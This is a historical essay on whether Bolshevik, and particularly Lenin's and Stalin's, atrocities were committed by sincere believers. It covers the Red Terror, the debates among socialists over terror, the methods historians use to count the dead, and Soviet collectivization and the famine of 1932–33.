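# Atrocities committed by sincere idealists with state power

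## What counts as a sincere utopian, and how historians can tell

Several twentieth-century governments set out to remake whole societies for the good of their people, and killed or starved hundreds of thousands or millions of them in the process. The main cases are the Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917 and built the Soviet Union; the Chinese Communist Party under Mao Zedong, which won its civil war in 1949; and the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. Many of the leaders who gave the orders seem to have thought they were helping humanity. This is puzzling because we usually explain mass killing by hatred or love of power, and neither easily fits people who spent their youth in the cause of the poor.

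The puzzle is relevant today to proposals to raise human intelligence far beyond its current range, for example by genetic selection. Supporters generally expect that smarter people with good intentions would do good with great power, and these governments are the closest historical test of what confident, well-meaning people do with such power.

A utopian project is a plan to remake a whole society into a permanently better one, which its advocates consider worth very large sacrifices in the present. Sincerity means holding one's professed beliefs in private as well as in public, and acting on them even against one's own interests. A sincere believer may still be cruel or mistaken, and may lie constantly for the sake of the cause.

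### The minimum of Marxism-Leninism

All three movements took their ideas from Marxism-Leninism, the official doctrine that Soviet leaders built from the writings of Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and Vladimir Lenin. Marxists hold that the way a society produces its goods (the "base") shapes its laws, politics and ideas (the "superstructure"). In their view, production divides people into classes with opposed interests, which under capitalism are those who own the factories and land and those who work for wages. They believe that class struggle drives history and ends when the workers take power and abolish private ownership, after which classes disappear.

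This is a prediction as well as a hope, and communists drew their authority from the prediction. Erik van Ree's *Stalin as a Marxist Philosopher* (2000) traces how they did so. In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels credited communists with an insight into the course and results of the workers' movement that most workers lacked, though they still expected the workers to free themselves. Lenin went further in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902). He argued that workers left alone would get only as far as trade unionism, which he considered a form of bourgeois ideology. A party had to bring them socialist consciousness from outside and combat their spontaneous leanings. In his account, this vanguard party knows the workers' real interests and acts in their name. Georgy Plekhanov, the senior Russian Marxist of the time, objected that the workers would reach socialism without help, only more slowly,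 and that a party could only speed them up.

The quarrel matters in practice. For Plekhanov, a worker who disagrees with the party is merely behind, but if Lenin is right, he is under the enemy's influence, and his disagreement gives the party no reason to suspect that it is mistaken. Lenin softened the claim during the revolution of 1905, when he admitted that workers could become revolutionary on their own, but van Ree notes that he still thought they would end up serving the bourgeoisie without the party.

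Stephen Kotkin, the American historian who is writing a multivolume life of Joseph Stalin, gave an example of the practical consequences of such theory in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, Power, and the Art of Biography* (2024). In the 1920s a communist party ruled a countryside of small farmers who in effect owned their land and sold in markets. Marxist-Leninists believed that a society's economic base determines its political superstructure, so any good Marxist-Leninist would conclude that market farming would eventually bring down the party unless the party got rid of it. By this logic, better-off peasants, whom the Soviets called kulaks and Kotkin describes as people with more than two cows, were a danger whatever they had done individually. They were class enemies, meaning people considered hostile because of their social origin.

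### Four tests, and Stalin as the hard case

To judge whether a leader meant what he professed, historians can compare his private papers with his public speech, ask whether he held the beliefs before they could bring him power, and look at what he gave up for them and what he did when they worked against his interests. A clever cynic might pass any one of these tests, so they are more reliable together.

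These tests of sincerity are hardest to apply to Stalin, who dominated the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in 1953. For decades scholars typically saw him as a pragmatist who wanted power for its own sake and quoted Marx to make that look principled. Priestland, in *Stalin as Bolshevik romantic*, recalls that his commitment to Marxism was described as "skin-deep". If this view is right, the Bolshevik responsible for the most deaths was not a utopian, and there is less to explain about how sincere idealists come to commit atrocities.

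Historians can check for cynicism by comparing what leaders said in public and in private. A cynic should talk Marxism in public and something else among friends. Davies and Harris report in *Joseph Stalin* that after the Soviet archives opened, historians found Stalin using Marxist concepts even in his most intimate letters to Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, two of his closest lieutenants. Kotkin, after eleven years of studying the documents, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the communist leaders "spoke the same way behind closed doors as they did in public". In the same interview he described ruthless, cold-blooded decisions alongside a sincere commitment to social justice.

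Stalin's marginal notes also suggest that he was sincere. In *Stalin and Marxism* (1997), Van Ree concluded from the notes in Stalin's private library that he felt he generally agreed with Marx, Engels and Lenin until the end of his life. In *Stalin's Library* (2022), Roberts studied the nearly 400 surviving items that Stalin marked and found no hint of reservations about the communist cause. Marginal notes are better evidence of sincerity than letters to subordinates, which are written for an audience.

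Sheila Fitzpatrick, a leading historian of the Soviet Union, is more cautious. In *Just like that* (2018), a review of Kotkin's second volume, she describes Stalin as a tricky man whose public statements were often deliberately misleading, and whose personal archive is so carefully crafted that she calls it a work of art. Kotkin reconstructs the information that crossed Stalin's desk on a typical day, but nobody can tell from this what made an impression on him, and she thinks the inner man remains hidden. According to the Hoover Institution, speakers at the Politburo, the party's top committee, could also edit the transcripts afterwards, and Stalin cut about half of his own remarks from a meeting in November 1932.

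Many of the remarks he cut were wisecracks and jibes at colleagues, so in that instance he was protecting his dignity rather than hiding a second set of beliefs. Perhaps the silences should worry me-too historians more than the gaps do.

Scholars who work on Stalin's papers are frank about what is missing. Getty (2024), reviewing Roberts's book, says that Stalin's notes in the margins hold no revelations about collectivization or terror, and that an archive official told him thieves had taken a heavily annotated copy of Machiavelli's *The Prince*. Roberts treats the thousands of files in Stalin's personal archive as official papers, not private ones. He also records one plain case of a double standard. Stalin publicly backed the botanist Trofim Lysenko, who held that every science had a class character, but privately scribbled on Lysenko's report, "Ha-ha-ha . . . And Mathematics? And Darwinism?"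 Stalin was mocking a silly extension of the doctrine, which falls well short of doubting the doctrine itself.

Fear makes this test less reliable for everyone below Stalin. *Soviet History During the Great Terror*, a critical essay on recent histories, points out that documents of the 1930s contain few direct signs of fear because everyone knew what they could safely say. A subordinate's orthodox letter is therefore weak evidence that he believed what he wrote. By then Stalin had nobody to fear in that way.

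The second test, belief before power, is easier. Kotkin dates Stalin's deep Marxist convictions to his years in the seminary at Tiflis (now Tbilisi). Van Ree follows him through letters from 1904, a 1905 pamphlet, and the 1906–07 essay "Anarchism or Socialism?", an exposition of Marxist philosophy. In the letters and pamphlet, Stalin defended Lenin on the vanguard party, though in substance he repeated Plekhanov. In the pamphlet he compared a workers' movement without socialism to a ship without a compass, which would eventually reach shore, but late and after more dangers. He took up this cause when an ambitious cynic in the Russian Empire had better prospects elsewhere.

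Evidence about a leader's early life needs care, because people remember it in light of what the leader did later. Kotkin refuses to use retrospective memoirs of Stalin for that reason. *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine of 1931–1934* (Ellman 2005) opens with an acquaintance's recollection that in 1891–92 Lenin opposed feeding the starving because he saw famine as a progressive force that drove peasants into the towns. If accurate, the recollection shows that Lenin held this belief before he had power. But Ellman cautions in a note that the acquaintance was writing more than thirty years later, in an émigré journal.

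Personal sacrifice is the weakest test in Stalin's case, partly because most of the sacrifice falls on other people once a revolutionary rules. He lived for years as an underground revolutionary without a settled home, which shows commitment to something, but people also take such risks for glory. Kotkin writes that Stalin offered to resign as the party's general secretary six times in the 1920s, and that his colleagues refused each time because they thought nobody else was so dedicated or able. The offers may have been genuine, but they were also an easy way to make rivals declare their support.

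Stalin's actions when his beliefs became dangerous to act on are stronger evidence of his sincerity. In 1928 voluntary collective farms covered about 1 percent of arable land, and even convinced communists doubted that the party could force the rest of the peasantry into them. Stalin forced them in anyway, and continued through a famine that, on Kotkin's account, endangered the party's own rule. A man interested only in keeping power would have had good reason to stop. Sandle (2003), reviewing van Ree's book on Stalin's political thought, reports a similar central claim, that Stalin often held to his basic ideas when all the evidence suggested he should abandon them.

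This needs two qualifications. First, Fitzpatrick finds Kotkin's Stalin more or less free of ideology in foreign policy, where he dropped the anti-fascist line without regret to sign the pact with Hitler in 1939. Second, Sandle complains that van Ree never uses doctrine to explain why collectivization came so suddenly, at the end of 1929, and so violently. Stalin concluded from Marxism that private farming had to end, but Marxism did not specify when or how.

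In *Stalinism and the Politics of Mobilization*, the Oxford historian David Priestland tries to identify what kind of Marxist would act like this. He rejects the idea of a single blueprint and describes competing strains of Bolshevism. One trusted in economic laws and technique, the other in will, enthusiasm and heroism, and Stalin leaned to the second while mixing in the first. Someone who thinks this way can blame failure on people not believing hard enough. Stalin told a party congress in 1939 that the lower the political consciousness of officials, the more probable were disruption and failure in their work. Roberts similarly observes that when results disappointed him, Stalin blamed the people and never the cause. Van Ree (2008), reviewing Priestland's book, accepts much of this but doubts that it explains the Great Terror, the mass arrests and executions of 1937–38, which he attributes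 to a paranoid obsession with state security. He still thinks Stalin saw the victims as class enemies.

My own reading of the balance would be beside the point, but the evidence favours sincerity about the cause.

 

Stalin could be sincere about communism and still knowingly use false charges to defend it. Davies and Harris describe how he personally helped to script the Moscow show trials, and how the alleged conspiracy changed from one year to the next. They call the question of what he believed about the conspiracy complex.

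### How historians count the dead

Executions are the easiest deaths to count because the police kept lists. Timothy Snyder, in the New York Review of Books' *Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?*, gives 682,691 people killed in the Great Terror, with a few hundred thousand more shot in smaller actions. Deaths in camps and during deportation are harder to count. Registers exist, but prisoners released when close to death may be missing from every total.

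For famines there is usually no list at all, and historians estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect had earlier death rates continued. The calculation for each year is simple:

excess deaths = (death rate in the famine − normal death rate) × population

If a region of 50 million people normally has 20 deaths per thousand people each year and has 40 in a famine year, the excess is one million deaths. If the normal rate was really 25, the excess is 750,000. Famine also disrupts the registration of deaths, and officials may hide them. For China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign that began in 1958, ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* gives a range from the mid-20 millions to 45 million deaths. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimates 35 million and the historian Frank Dikötter 45 million.

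Totals for a whole regime also vary because authors count different kinds of deaths. Snyder estimates that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about six million civilians, compared with estimates of twenty million or more before the archives opened. In a passage from his book *Bloodlands* reproduced on the history blog Holocaust Controversies (2010), he raises this to perhaps nine million by adding foreseeable deaths from famine, ethnic cleansing and long stays in camps. Kotkin holds Stalin responsible for 18 to 20 million deaths, and his figure for famine alone, more than ten million, exceeds Snyder's total.

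### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen deaths

A death is intended when the killer aims at it, as when the police shoot a man. It is foreseen when a leader knows that his policy will kill people, or is already killing them, but pursues it for another purpose. It is unforeseen when he does not expect it, though he may still be to blame for not finding out.

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 shows how much these distinctions can matter. Snyder counts 3.3 million Soviet citizens, mostly Ukrainians, as deliberately starved. Kotkin concludes that the famine was Stalin's responsibility but "was not intentional". Accepting Kotkin's view would reduce Snyder's count of deliberate killings from six million to about 2.7 million, without changing the number of people who died.

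Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended the famine of 1932–33. Ellman, in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, suggests that starvation was a cheap substitute for deportations that the government had cancelled. Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet famine of 1932-33*, call Stalin's policies ruthless and brutal but see no serious grounds for a conscious policy of starvation. In the same reply, they quote Ellman's concession that the intended deaths may have been only a small part of the total. Penner (1998) divides historians who believe in intent into those who think the government planned the famine beforehand and those who think its policies caused a famine that it then exploited.

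Death rates alone cannot show whether leaders intended to kill a particular group. *The Political-Economic Causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, a statistical study, found that mortality rose with the ethnic Ukrainian share of the population, and presents this as strong evidence that policy caused the higher Ukrainian toll. But a policy can cause more deaths in one group without anyone having sought them. By Kotkin's figures, Kazakhs lost up to 1.4 million of 6.5 million people, about twice the Ukrainian proportion, and he does not think Stalin was trying to exterminate either group.

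A leader may not foresee the first deaths a policy causes but foresee the later ones. R. W. Davies, as Davies and Harris summarise him, holds that Stalin failed to anticipate the disastrous effect of the grain collections of 1931 and 1932. Kotkin finds that Stalin then refused to ease the pressure when reports came in that peasants were starving. To tell which deaths a leader foresaw, a historian has to establish what reports reached him and when, but that record is thinner than it should be because some officials were afraid to send bad news.

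## Lenin and the Red Terror, 1917–1922

The Red Terror was the campaign of arrests, hostage-taking and executions that the Bolsheviks ran during the Russian civil war. Historians can establish what Lenin knew and when more easily than they can for Stalin and the famine of 1932–33, because Lenin and his officials ordered the killing in writing and printed many of the orders. It is harder to explain how the Bolsheviks, who opposed the death penalty when they took power, came within a year to reprimand provincial officials for shooting too few people.

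### From abolition to the Cheka

Before 1914, European socialists generally opposed the death penalty. In *Terrorism and Communism*, Karl Kautsky (1919), Germany's leading Marxist theorist, calls its abolition a perfectly obvious demand for any social democrat. The congress that installed Lenin's government voted to abolish it in October 1917. Leon Trotsky, who organised the seizure of power and later commanded the Red Army, recalled after Lenin's death that the vote had made Lenin furious, because he thought nobody could make a revolution without firing squads. If Trotsky remembered correctly, Lenin already expected to need terror when the civil war had barely begun.

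Trotsky saw little to regret in the Bolsheviks' reversal on the death penalty. In *Terrorism and Communism* (1920), his reply to Kautsky's book of the same title, he explains that they had opposed it because the previous government used it on soldiers who refused to fight in an imperialist war. By this account, they had objected less to execution itself than to who carried it out and who was killed.

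In *Lenin's Terror* (2012), the historian James Ryan traces Lenin's thinking about violence throughout his career. Ryan argues that ideology mattered most among the party leaders, though tsarist oppression, the First World War and the weakness of the new state all shaped how they acted on it. The Bolsheviks blamed the world war on capitalism, so they could see a civil war against capitalism as a just war that would end such slaughter.

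The government founded the Cheka, its political police, in December 1917 and put Felix Dzerzhinsky in charge. He had recently said that the Bolsheviks' task was to "channel and direct the hate" of the oppressed and their legitimate desire for revenge, in a speech that the blog Exploring Real History (2017) reposts from *The Black Book of Communism*. The Cheka began as a small investigating body. When the German army advanced on Petrograd in February 1918, the government authorised summary shooting of enemy agents and other offenders, and in June it allowed the courts to impose the death penalty again. There were hundreds of local Chekas by late 1918, according to the blog Peter's Russia (2013).

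Dzerzhinsky is one of the clearest cases of a sincere believer in this period. He came from a Polish noble family and wanted as a boy to be a Catholic priest, but turned to revolution in his teens. He spent about eleven of the next twenty years in tsarist prisons, exile and penal servitude, until the February Revolution of 1917 freed him from a Moscow jail with his health damaged. He held his beliefs long before they could bring him power, and he suffered more for them than Stalin did. At the Cheka he worked through the night, slept in his office and lived on plain food.

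In an interview in the summer of 1918, Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the Cheka, said that it stood for organised terror and had to defend the revolution even if its sword sometimes fell on the innocent. His honesty did not help his prisoners, whose families might have been able to bribe a corrupt police chief.

### Penza and the decree on Red Terror

By the summer of 1918 the Bolsheviks held little more than central Russia. The towns were short of bread, and the government sent armed detachments into the villages to take grain. On 5 August peasants in Penza province, south-east of Moscow, revolted. Lenin telegraphed the local leaders on 9 August, demanding "ruthless mass terror" against kulaks, priests and White Guards (the Bolsheviks' term for supporters of the anti-communist armies) and telling them to lock up suspects in a camp outside the city.

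Two days later Lenin sent what is now known as the hanging order, his *Telegram to Comrades Kuraev, Bosh, Minkin, and other Penza communists* (1918). He told them to hang at least 100 "notorious kulaks" where people could see it, publish their names, take all their grain and choose hostages. He wanted people for hundreds of kilometres around to see and tremble. In a postscript he added, "Find tougher people."

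Lenin set a minimum number of hangings before anyone had established who had done what. He chose hanging for its effect on onlookers, so he intended these deaths. Soviet editors printed his telegrams to Penza of 9 and 19 August, but historians could read the hanging order only after the party archives opened.

It is less clear how fully the Penza communists obeyed. On 19 August Lenin complained that they had reported nothing definite and called their inactivity criminal. Minkin, one of the men he had named in the order, refused to carry out a decision to send a food official and fifty Latvian soldiers against the rebels. The telegrams prove what Lenin wanted, but are poor evidence of how many people died. On 20 August Lenin (1918) sent a similar order to the communists of Livny, another rebellious district, congratulating them on their energy and telling them to hang the kulak ringleaders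 and take hostages.

On 30 August 1918, an assassin killed Moisei Uritsky, the head of the Petrograd Cheka. The same day, as Claudin recounts in *Democracy and Dictatorship in Lenin and Kautsky*, Fanny Kaplan shot and seriously wounded Lenin outside a factory. Kaplan belonged to the Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant socialist party.

*Intensification of the Red Terror* (1918) reproduces the order that Grigory Petrovsky, the commissar of internal affairs, sent out on 4 September. He complained that for all the talk of mass terror it "really does not exist". He ordered local soviets to arrest every Right Socialist Revolutionary they knew of, take large numbers of hostages from the bourgeoisie and the officers, carry out mass shootings at the least sign of resistance, and report any colleagues who hesitated. A decree the next day, quoted in *On September 5, 1918, the decree "On Red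 Terror" was published*, ordered the Cheka to isolate class enemies in concentration camps, shoot suspected counter-revolutionaries, and publish the names of those shot and the reasons. In Petrograd the Cheka announced that it had shot about 500 hostages.

In a note reprinted in *Terror and its Defense*, diplomats from neutral countries protested in September against events in Petrograd and Moscow, including the arrest of hundreds of people "whose only crime is to belong to the middle classes". Hostages are shot for what other people do, so a government has to choose them on some basis other than their own conduct. The Bolsheviks chose them by class, and later by political party as well. In March 1919 Dzerzhinsky proclaimed that he would hold arrested Left Socialist Revolutionaries and Mensheviks, the rival Marxist party, as hostages for the behaviour of their comrades who were still free.

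In the autumn of 1918 Martin Latsis, a senior Cheka officer, wrote in a Cheka journal that the police were destroying the bourgeoisie as a class rather than fighting individuals. He told investigators not to look for evidence that the accused had acted or spoken against Soviet power. They should first ask about the accused's class, origins, education and profession, and let the answers decide his fate.

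Within months, Lenin wrote that there was no need to go to such absurd lengths. Practice also didn't fully match the theory. A reader's comment under libcom's *Lenin orders massacre prostitutes 1918* cites the historian Ratkovskii's count for August 1918 in Nizhny Novgorod, where Latsis then ran the Cheka. The Cheka there shot 101 people, 76 on political grounds and 25 for other offences such as speculation, so charges were still being recorded.

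### Terror after the Whites had lost

The terror continued after the White armies lost, which suggests that it was not purely a weapon against them. It seemed to be ending in January 1920, when the government, with the main White armies beaten, again abolished the death penalty. But the government restored the penalty in May, during the war with Poland. The largest operations of 1921 were against peasants, workers and sailors, in whose name the party ruled.

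Peasants in Tambov province, south-east of Moscow, rebelled in 1920 against the seizure of their grain. The army broke the revolt in the summer of 1921. Its commanders told troops to shoot anyone who refused to give his name, to take the families of rebels hostage, and to clear the forests with poison gas, though how much gas they used is uncertain. In some villages, according to an official document of the time, the Bolsheviks shot every eleventh person or even every third.

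The Kronstadt rising was more embarrassing for the Bolsheviks because the sailors at this naval base outside Petrograd had been among their strongest supporters in 1917. In March 1921 the sailors demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, freedom of speech for workers, peasants and the left-wing parties, and the release of socialist prisoners. The Red Army attacked across the frozen sea and took the fortress. Over the next few months tribunals sentenced more than 2,000 people to death and sent more than 6,000 to prison or camps.

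But Lenin also gave way on the economy. In the same month the party replaced grain seizures with a fixed tax and let peasants sell what was left. This began the New Economic Policy. He could evidently recognise that a plan was failing once there was famine and armed revolt.

### How many people died

Kautsky wrote in the spring of 1919 that he had heard estimates of 6,000 to about 18,000 Cheka victims. These excluded the victims of the army's punitive expeditions, whose number he considered incalculable. Latsis published an official total of 12,733 Cheka executions for 1918 to 1920, which historians generally regard as much too low. In the 1930s, the American journalist William Henry Chamberlin put the number of executions in the civil war at about 50,000.

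Ryan gives an average of 28,000 executions a year from December 1917 to February 1922, when the government replaced the Cheka with a new political police. That comes to nearly 120,000. George Leggett, in *The Cheka* (1981), estimates 140,000 executions and about as many deaths in the suppression of uprisings. Because the second figure includes people who died fighting, his combined total of 280,000 is not comparable with Latsis's. Melgunov, an émigré opponent of the regime, collected figures year by year in *"Red Terror" in Russia* (1924), and his totals need the same caution as the regime's own.

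These counts exclude people killed by the White armies and the several million who died in the famine of 1921–22, which resulted from both drought and grain seizures.

### Trotsky's case for terror

Socialists argued about the terror while it was happening. Kautsky attacked the Bolsheviks in two books. Lenin answered the first, and Trotsky answered the second in *Terrorism and Communism*, which he wrote while directing the war. *Trotsky's Brilliant Flame and Broken Reed* (Lande, 2004) describes Trotsky's book as candid and impassioned, and it is. Trotsky was trying to win over European socialist parties, and a cynic in his place would have denied the terror or blamed it on subordinates.

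Trotsky reasons from ends to means roughly as follows:

1. Socialism requires the abolition of private property in the means of production. The owners will never agree to this, so the workers must take the state and rule by dictatorship.
2. "Who aims at the end cannot reject the means." Anyone who wants socialism must therefore secure the dictatorship at any cost.
3. The old owners will fight back with conspiracies, revolts and foreign armies, and will stop only if they find it too dangerous.
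4. Prison does not frighten people who expect their own side to return to power soon, but shooting does. The choice between them is therefore a matter of expediency and not of principle.
5. Terror works as war does, because it "kills individuals, and intimidates thousands".
6. Whoever rejects terror in principle therefore rejects the dictatorship, and with it socialism.

Much of the Bolsheviks' defence of terror was ordinary wartime reasoning. Trotsky pointed out that Lincoln's government had jailed Southern sympathisers without trial and that the French Jacobins had ruled by terror while four foreign armies were on their soil. He also had a good reply to the charge that the Bolsheviks had betrayed the sacredness of human life. He argued that anyone who would allow the killing of a murderer about to stab a child has given up that principle as an absolute.

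But the example justifies killing only the man with the knife, not his cousin or someone of the same profession. Trotsky's third step concerns people who conspire and revolt, but the Cheka also shot people who had done neither. He defended hostage-taking mainly by pointing out that the Paris Commune of 1871, which Kautsky admired, had also taken hostages. This is awkward for Kautsky, but it does not show that taking hostages is right.

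Trotsky's argument set no upper limit on the number of victims. He wrote that nobody had tried to estimate in advance how many the revolution would claim, and that the number would depend on how hard the owners resisted. An argument that a goal justifies its victims should include some estimate of how many there will be. By his reasoning, a rising number of victims would mean that the owners were resisting harder than expected, so it would give him no reason to reconsider.

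Trotsky had to explain why terror was wrong when the tsar used it. He answered that the tsar's police throttled workers who were fighting for socialism, while the Cheka shot landlords, capitalists and generals who wanted to restore capitalism. He also argued that terror could only delay a rising class but could hasten the end of a falling one. His moral distinction between the two police forces therefore depended largely on a Marxist prediction about which class would win.

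### Kautsky and Luxemburg

Kautsky thought the Bolsheviks' motives were "certainly of the best". He compared the idealists among them to the Spanish Inquisitors, who also sincerely believed that they possessed the truth and that only perverseness could make others disagree. He blamed the Bolsheviks' early decision to impose socialism even though Russia was too poor for it, its working class was too small, and most voters did not support them. When the freely elected Constituent Assembly met in January 1918 with the Bolsheviks in a minority, they dissolved it. Kautsky argued that civil war and terror followed from there, whatever anyone intended.

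He objected to Trotsky's second step on the grounds that an end justifies only the means compatible with it. He argued that socialism needs workers with initiative and a sense of duty to people outside their own circle, and that nobody acquires those from merciless punishment. He also warned that the swindlers who had joined the new regime, whom Lenin wanted shot, would end up doing the shooting, because the Cheka worked in secret and nobody could criticise it in print.

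Trotsky answered that the old ruling classes, and the foreign governments that armed them, had caused the civil war by resisting the revolution. Few people had died in the October revolution itself, and the Bolsheviks had released the hostile General Krasnov on his word of honour, after which he raised an army against them. Trotsky also noted that the parliamentary socialism Kautsky recommended had failed to prevent the First World War. His reply is a serious one, and whether circumstances or doctrine caused the violence is disputed in every later case. But the Bolsheviks closed the Constituent Assembly before most of the fighting, and their violence continued after the White armies had gone.

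Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary, was harder for Trotsky to dismiss because she wanted the revolution to succeed. She wrote *The Russian Revolution* in a German prison in 1918, and her colleague Paul Levi published it in 1922, after her death. She rejected Kautsky's advice to wait until Russia was ready for socialist revolution, and she praised Lenin and Trotsky for daring to act. She attributed much of the terror to war, German occupation and the failure of German workers to help Russia.

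Rosa Luxemburg argued that the Bolsheviks behaved as if the party had a finished formula for socialism and needed only to carry it out energetically. In her view, no party programme contained the many practical measures that socialism would require. People would have to find these by trial and error, and they could correct errors only if critics could speak. Freedom, she wrote, is always "freedom for the one who thinks differently", and she valued it more for its usefulness than for any abstract idea of justice. She expected that without elections and a free press, public life would die out, a few dozen leaders would rule through officials, and assassinations and the shooting of hostages would follow.

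Van Duin (2018) credits Rosa Luxemburg with foreseeing the bureaucratic dictatorship that Lenin's Russia became. She was less convincing on how a besieged government could allow unlimited freedom to people who were arming against it. Right-wing soldiers murdered her in Berlin in January 1919, and Trotsky could fairly have cited the murder in support of his third step.

Luxemburg had also warned that the real danger would begin when the Bolsheviks started to "make a virtue of necessity" and turn emergency measures into a theory. Trotsky's book did almost exactly that two years later. The Kronstadt revolt then tested his argument, because the rebels were neither landlords nor capitalists. The sailors were asking for roughly the freedoms that Luxemburg had thought indispensable, but Trotsky, as war commissar, demanded their unconditional surrender. The party congress that met during the siege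 accepted that the peasants had been right about grain. It also banned organised factions within the party, so even loyal Bolsheviks could no longer join together to tell the leaders they were wrong.

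## Soviet collectivization and the famine of 1932–33

Lenin's 1921 compromise with the peasants lasted until the winter of 1929–30, when Stalin forced them into collective farms. There they pooled their land, animals and tools and delivered part of the harvest to the state at prices the state set. By the end of 1933 at least five million people, most of them peasants, had died in the famine that followed. The leaders had made specific predictions about collective farming, so historians can compare these with what happened and see how the leaders responded when the predictions proved wrong.

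### What the leaders believed in 1929

The Bolsheviks thought that large farms would grow more than small ones. Soviet peasants worked about 25 million separate holdings, mostly with horses, and the party expected tractors and scientific methods to transform farming as factories had transformed manufacturing. In "A Year of Great Change", a November 1929 article, Stalin predicted that in about three years the Soviet Union would be one of the world's largest grain producers, if not the largest, but by late 1932 the famine was beginning.

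They also expected grain to pay for industry. The country needed foreign machinery, had little to sell abroad except farm products and raw materials, and had to feed a growing number of factory workers. In 1928 Stalin told the Central Committee that the peasants were paying a kind of tribute for industrialisation, and that this was unpleasant but necessary.

Peasants had been selling the state less grain than it wanted. The party's right wing argued that they would want to sell if factories made more tools, cloth and shoes, as Lev Kopelev (1980) recalls in *The Education of a True Believer*, a memoir of his youth as a communist activist in Ukraine. Stalin blamed the kulaks for hoarding. In a private letter to Molotov in August 1929, he wrote that offenders should be sacked at once and tried for "deceiving the state and sabotage", since otherwise the government would have only agitation and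 no grain (Stalin, 1929).

Finally, they believed that a socialist state could not rest on private farming. Stalin told a conference of Marxist agrarian scholars in December 1929 that Soviet power could not stand for long on two different foundations, large-scale socialist industry and scattered peasant plots. In the same speech he announced that the party would eliminate the kulaks as a class.

A bad harvest could be evidence against the belief that large farms grow more, but not against the belief that private farming would eventually destroy socialism. Anyone who held the second belief had a reason to keep the collective farms however little they produced.

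Davies and Wheatcroft find that Stalin's private and public statements about collectivization agree until perhaps the spring of 1932. He was convinced that it would quickly raise both the harvest and the peasants' standard of living, and they think he would have dismissed a warning of mass starvation as counter-revolutionary propaganda. The leaders assumed that tractors would replace horses within a few years and that only a small number of kulaks would object.

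### Dekulakization and the retreat of March 1930

In January 1930 the Politburo divided kulaks into three groups. It told the police to shoot or imprison those it considered active enemies, exile a second group with their families to remote regions, and move the rest onto poorer land nearby. It also gave the regions quotas, much as Lenin had told the Penza communists how many people to hang. The police exiled about two million peasants, often the more productive farmers. Officials could apply the label "kulak" or "kulak's henchman" to any peasant who resisted, even a poor one.

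Many peasants slaughtered and ate their animals rather than hand them over, and neglected those the collective farms took. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reports that between 1929 and 1932 the number of horses fell by 42 percent and the number of cattle by 40 percent. Horses pulled the ploughs, and few of the promised tractors had arrived. Peasant families had also traditionally survived bad harvests by eating their livestock, and now they had much less of it.

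Stalin (1930) called a halt to forced collectivization in *Dizzy with Success*, published in the party newspaper on 2 March 1930. He first boasted that half of all peasant farms had joined collectives by 20 February, more than double the target of the five-year plan. He then complained that officials in Turkestan had threatened peasants with armed force and the loss of their irrigation water, and that one zealot had ordered a farm to register every household's poultry within three days. "Collective farms must not be established by force", he wrote. He blamed the abuses on comrades who had become dizzy from easy victories.

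These reports of abuse were accurate, and Stalin evidently had good information. But he presented force as a violation of party policy, although he had encouraged the drive through the autumn and winter. Peasants believed him and left the collective farms, and the share of households in them fell from more than half to less than a quarter by the summer.

The party had believed that most peasants would support collectivization, but most of those who had joined left as soon as the threats eased. This was disconfirmation, evidence that a plan is failing or a belief behind it is false. The leaders concluded only that local officials had gone too fast. They resumed the pressure, and by the summer of 1932 more than 60 percent of rural households were in collective farms.

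### From falling harvests to famine

The harvest of 1930 was good, and the state collected far more grain than the year before. Kopelev remembers the Ukrainian total rising from 300 million poods in 1929 to 464 million in 1930 (a pood is about 16 kilograms). He and his friends took this as proof that collectivization had won, but the totals measured only the grain the state took, which could rise without peasants growing more.

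Official harvest figures from these years are inflated, so Markevich and colleagues estimated the real harvests from a classified report by Soviet planners. Their figures for Ukraine are below, in millions of tons. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Harvest | Grown | Taken by the state | Share taken | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% | 15.5 |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% | 9.5 |
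| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% | 4.9 |

In 1931 the harvest fell by more than a quarter, but the state took nearly as much grain as before. The collection total printed in the newspapers therefore barely changed, while the villages were left with much less. Where too little grain remained, peasants ate the seed they needed for the next sowing. After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians kept about half a kilogram of grain per person per day, including seed, against a need of 0.78 kilograms by the Soviet standard. Drought and other bad weather caused part of the decline in the harvest, and the loss of horses and farmers caused another part.

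Soviet leaders made some concessions. In May 1932 they lowered the grain quotas and let collective farms sell whatever was left at market prices. They then cut the national plan for the new harvest from 23.5 to 19.6 million tons, and the quota for Ukrainian peasants in three steps from 5.83 to 3.77 million. The last cut came in January 1933, when people were already starving. Grain exports fell from 4.8 million tons to 1.8 million the following year, but by the Soviet standard that was still enough grain to feed about six million people for a year.

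The state combined its concessions with more punishment. In June 1932 Stalin (1932) wrote privately that the party's first secretary in each region should be personally responsible for its grain. The law of 7 August, which he proposed, made the theft of collective farm property punishable by death. Peasants called it the law of the five ears of grain, because gleaning in the fields could break it. Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, counts more than 200,000 sentences in 1932 and 1933, normally of five to ten years in the camps, and more than 11,000 death sentences. The state executed far fewer people than the courts sentenced to death, partly because many judges and policemen thought the law barbaric and unworkable.

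On 6 December 1932 the Ukrainian leadership put six villages on a blacklist for "malicious sabotage" of the grain collection. The decree, translated in the document collection *Famine in Ukraine*, required officials to remove all goods from the village shops, forbid all trade and demand early repayment of loans. Officials later blacklisted many more villages, and they also confiscated food other than grain from villages that missed their quotas.

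On 22 January 1933 the Soviet leadership barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus, claiming that enemies of Soviet power had organised the exodus. By 20 March the police had caught 225,000 people and sent 87 percent of them home, often to villages without food.

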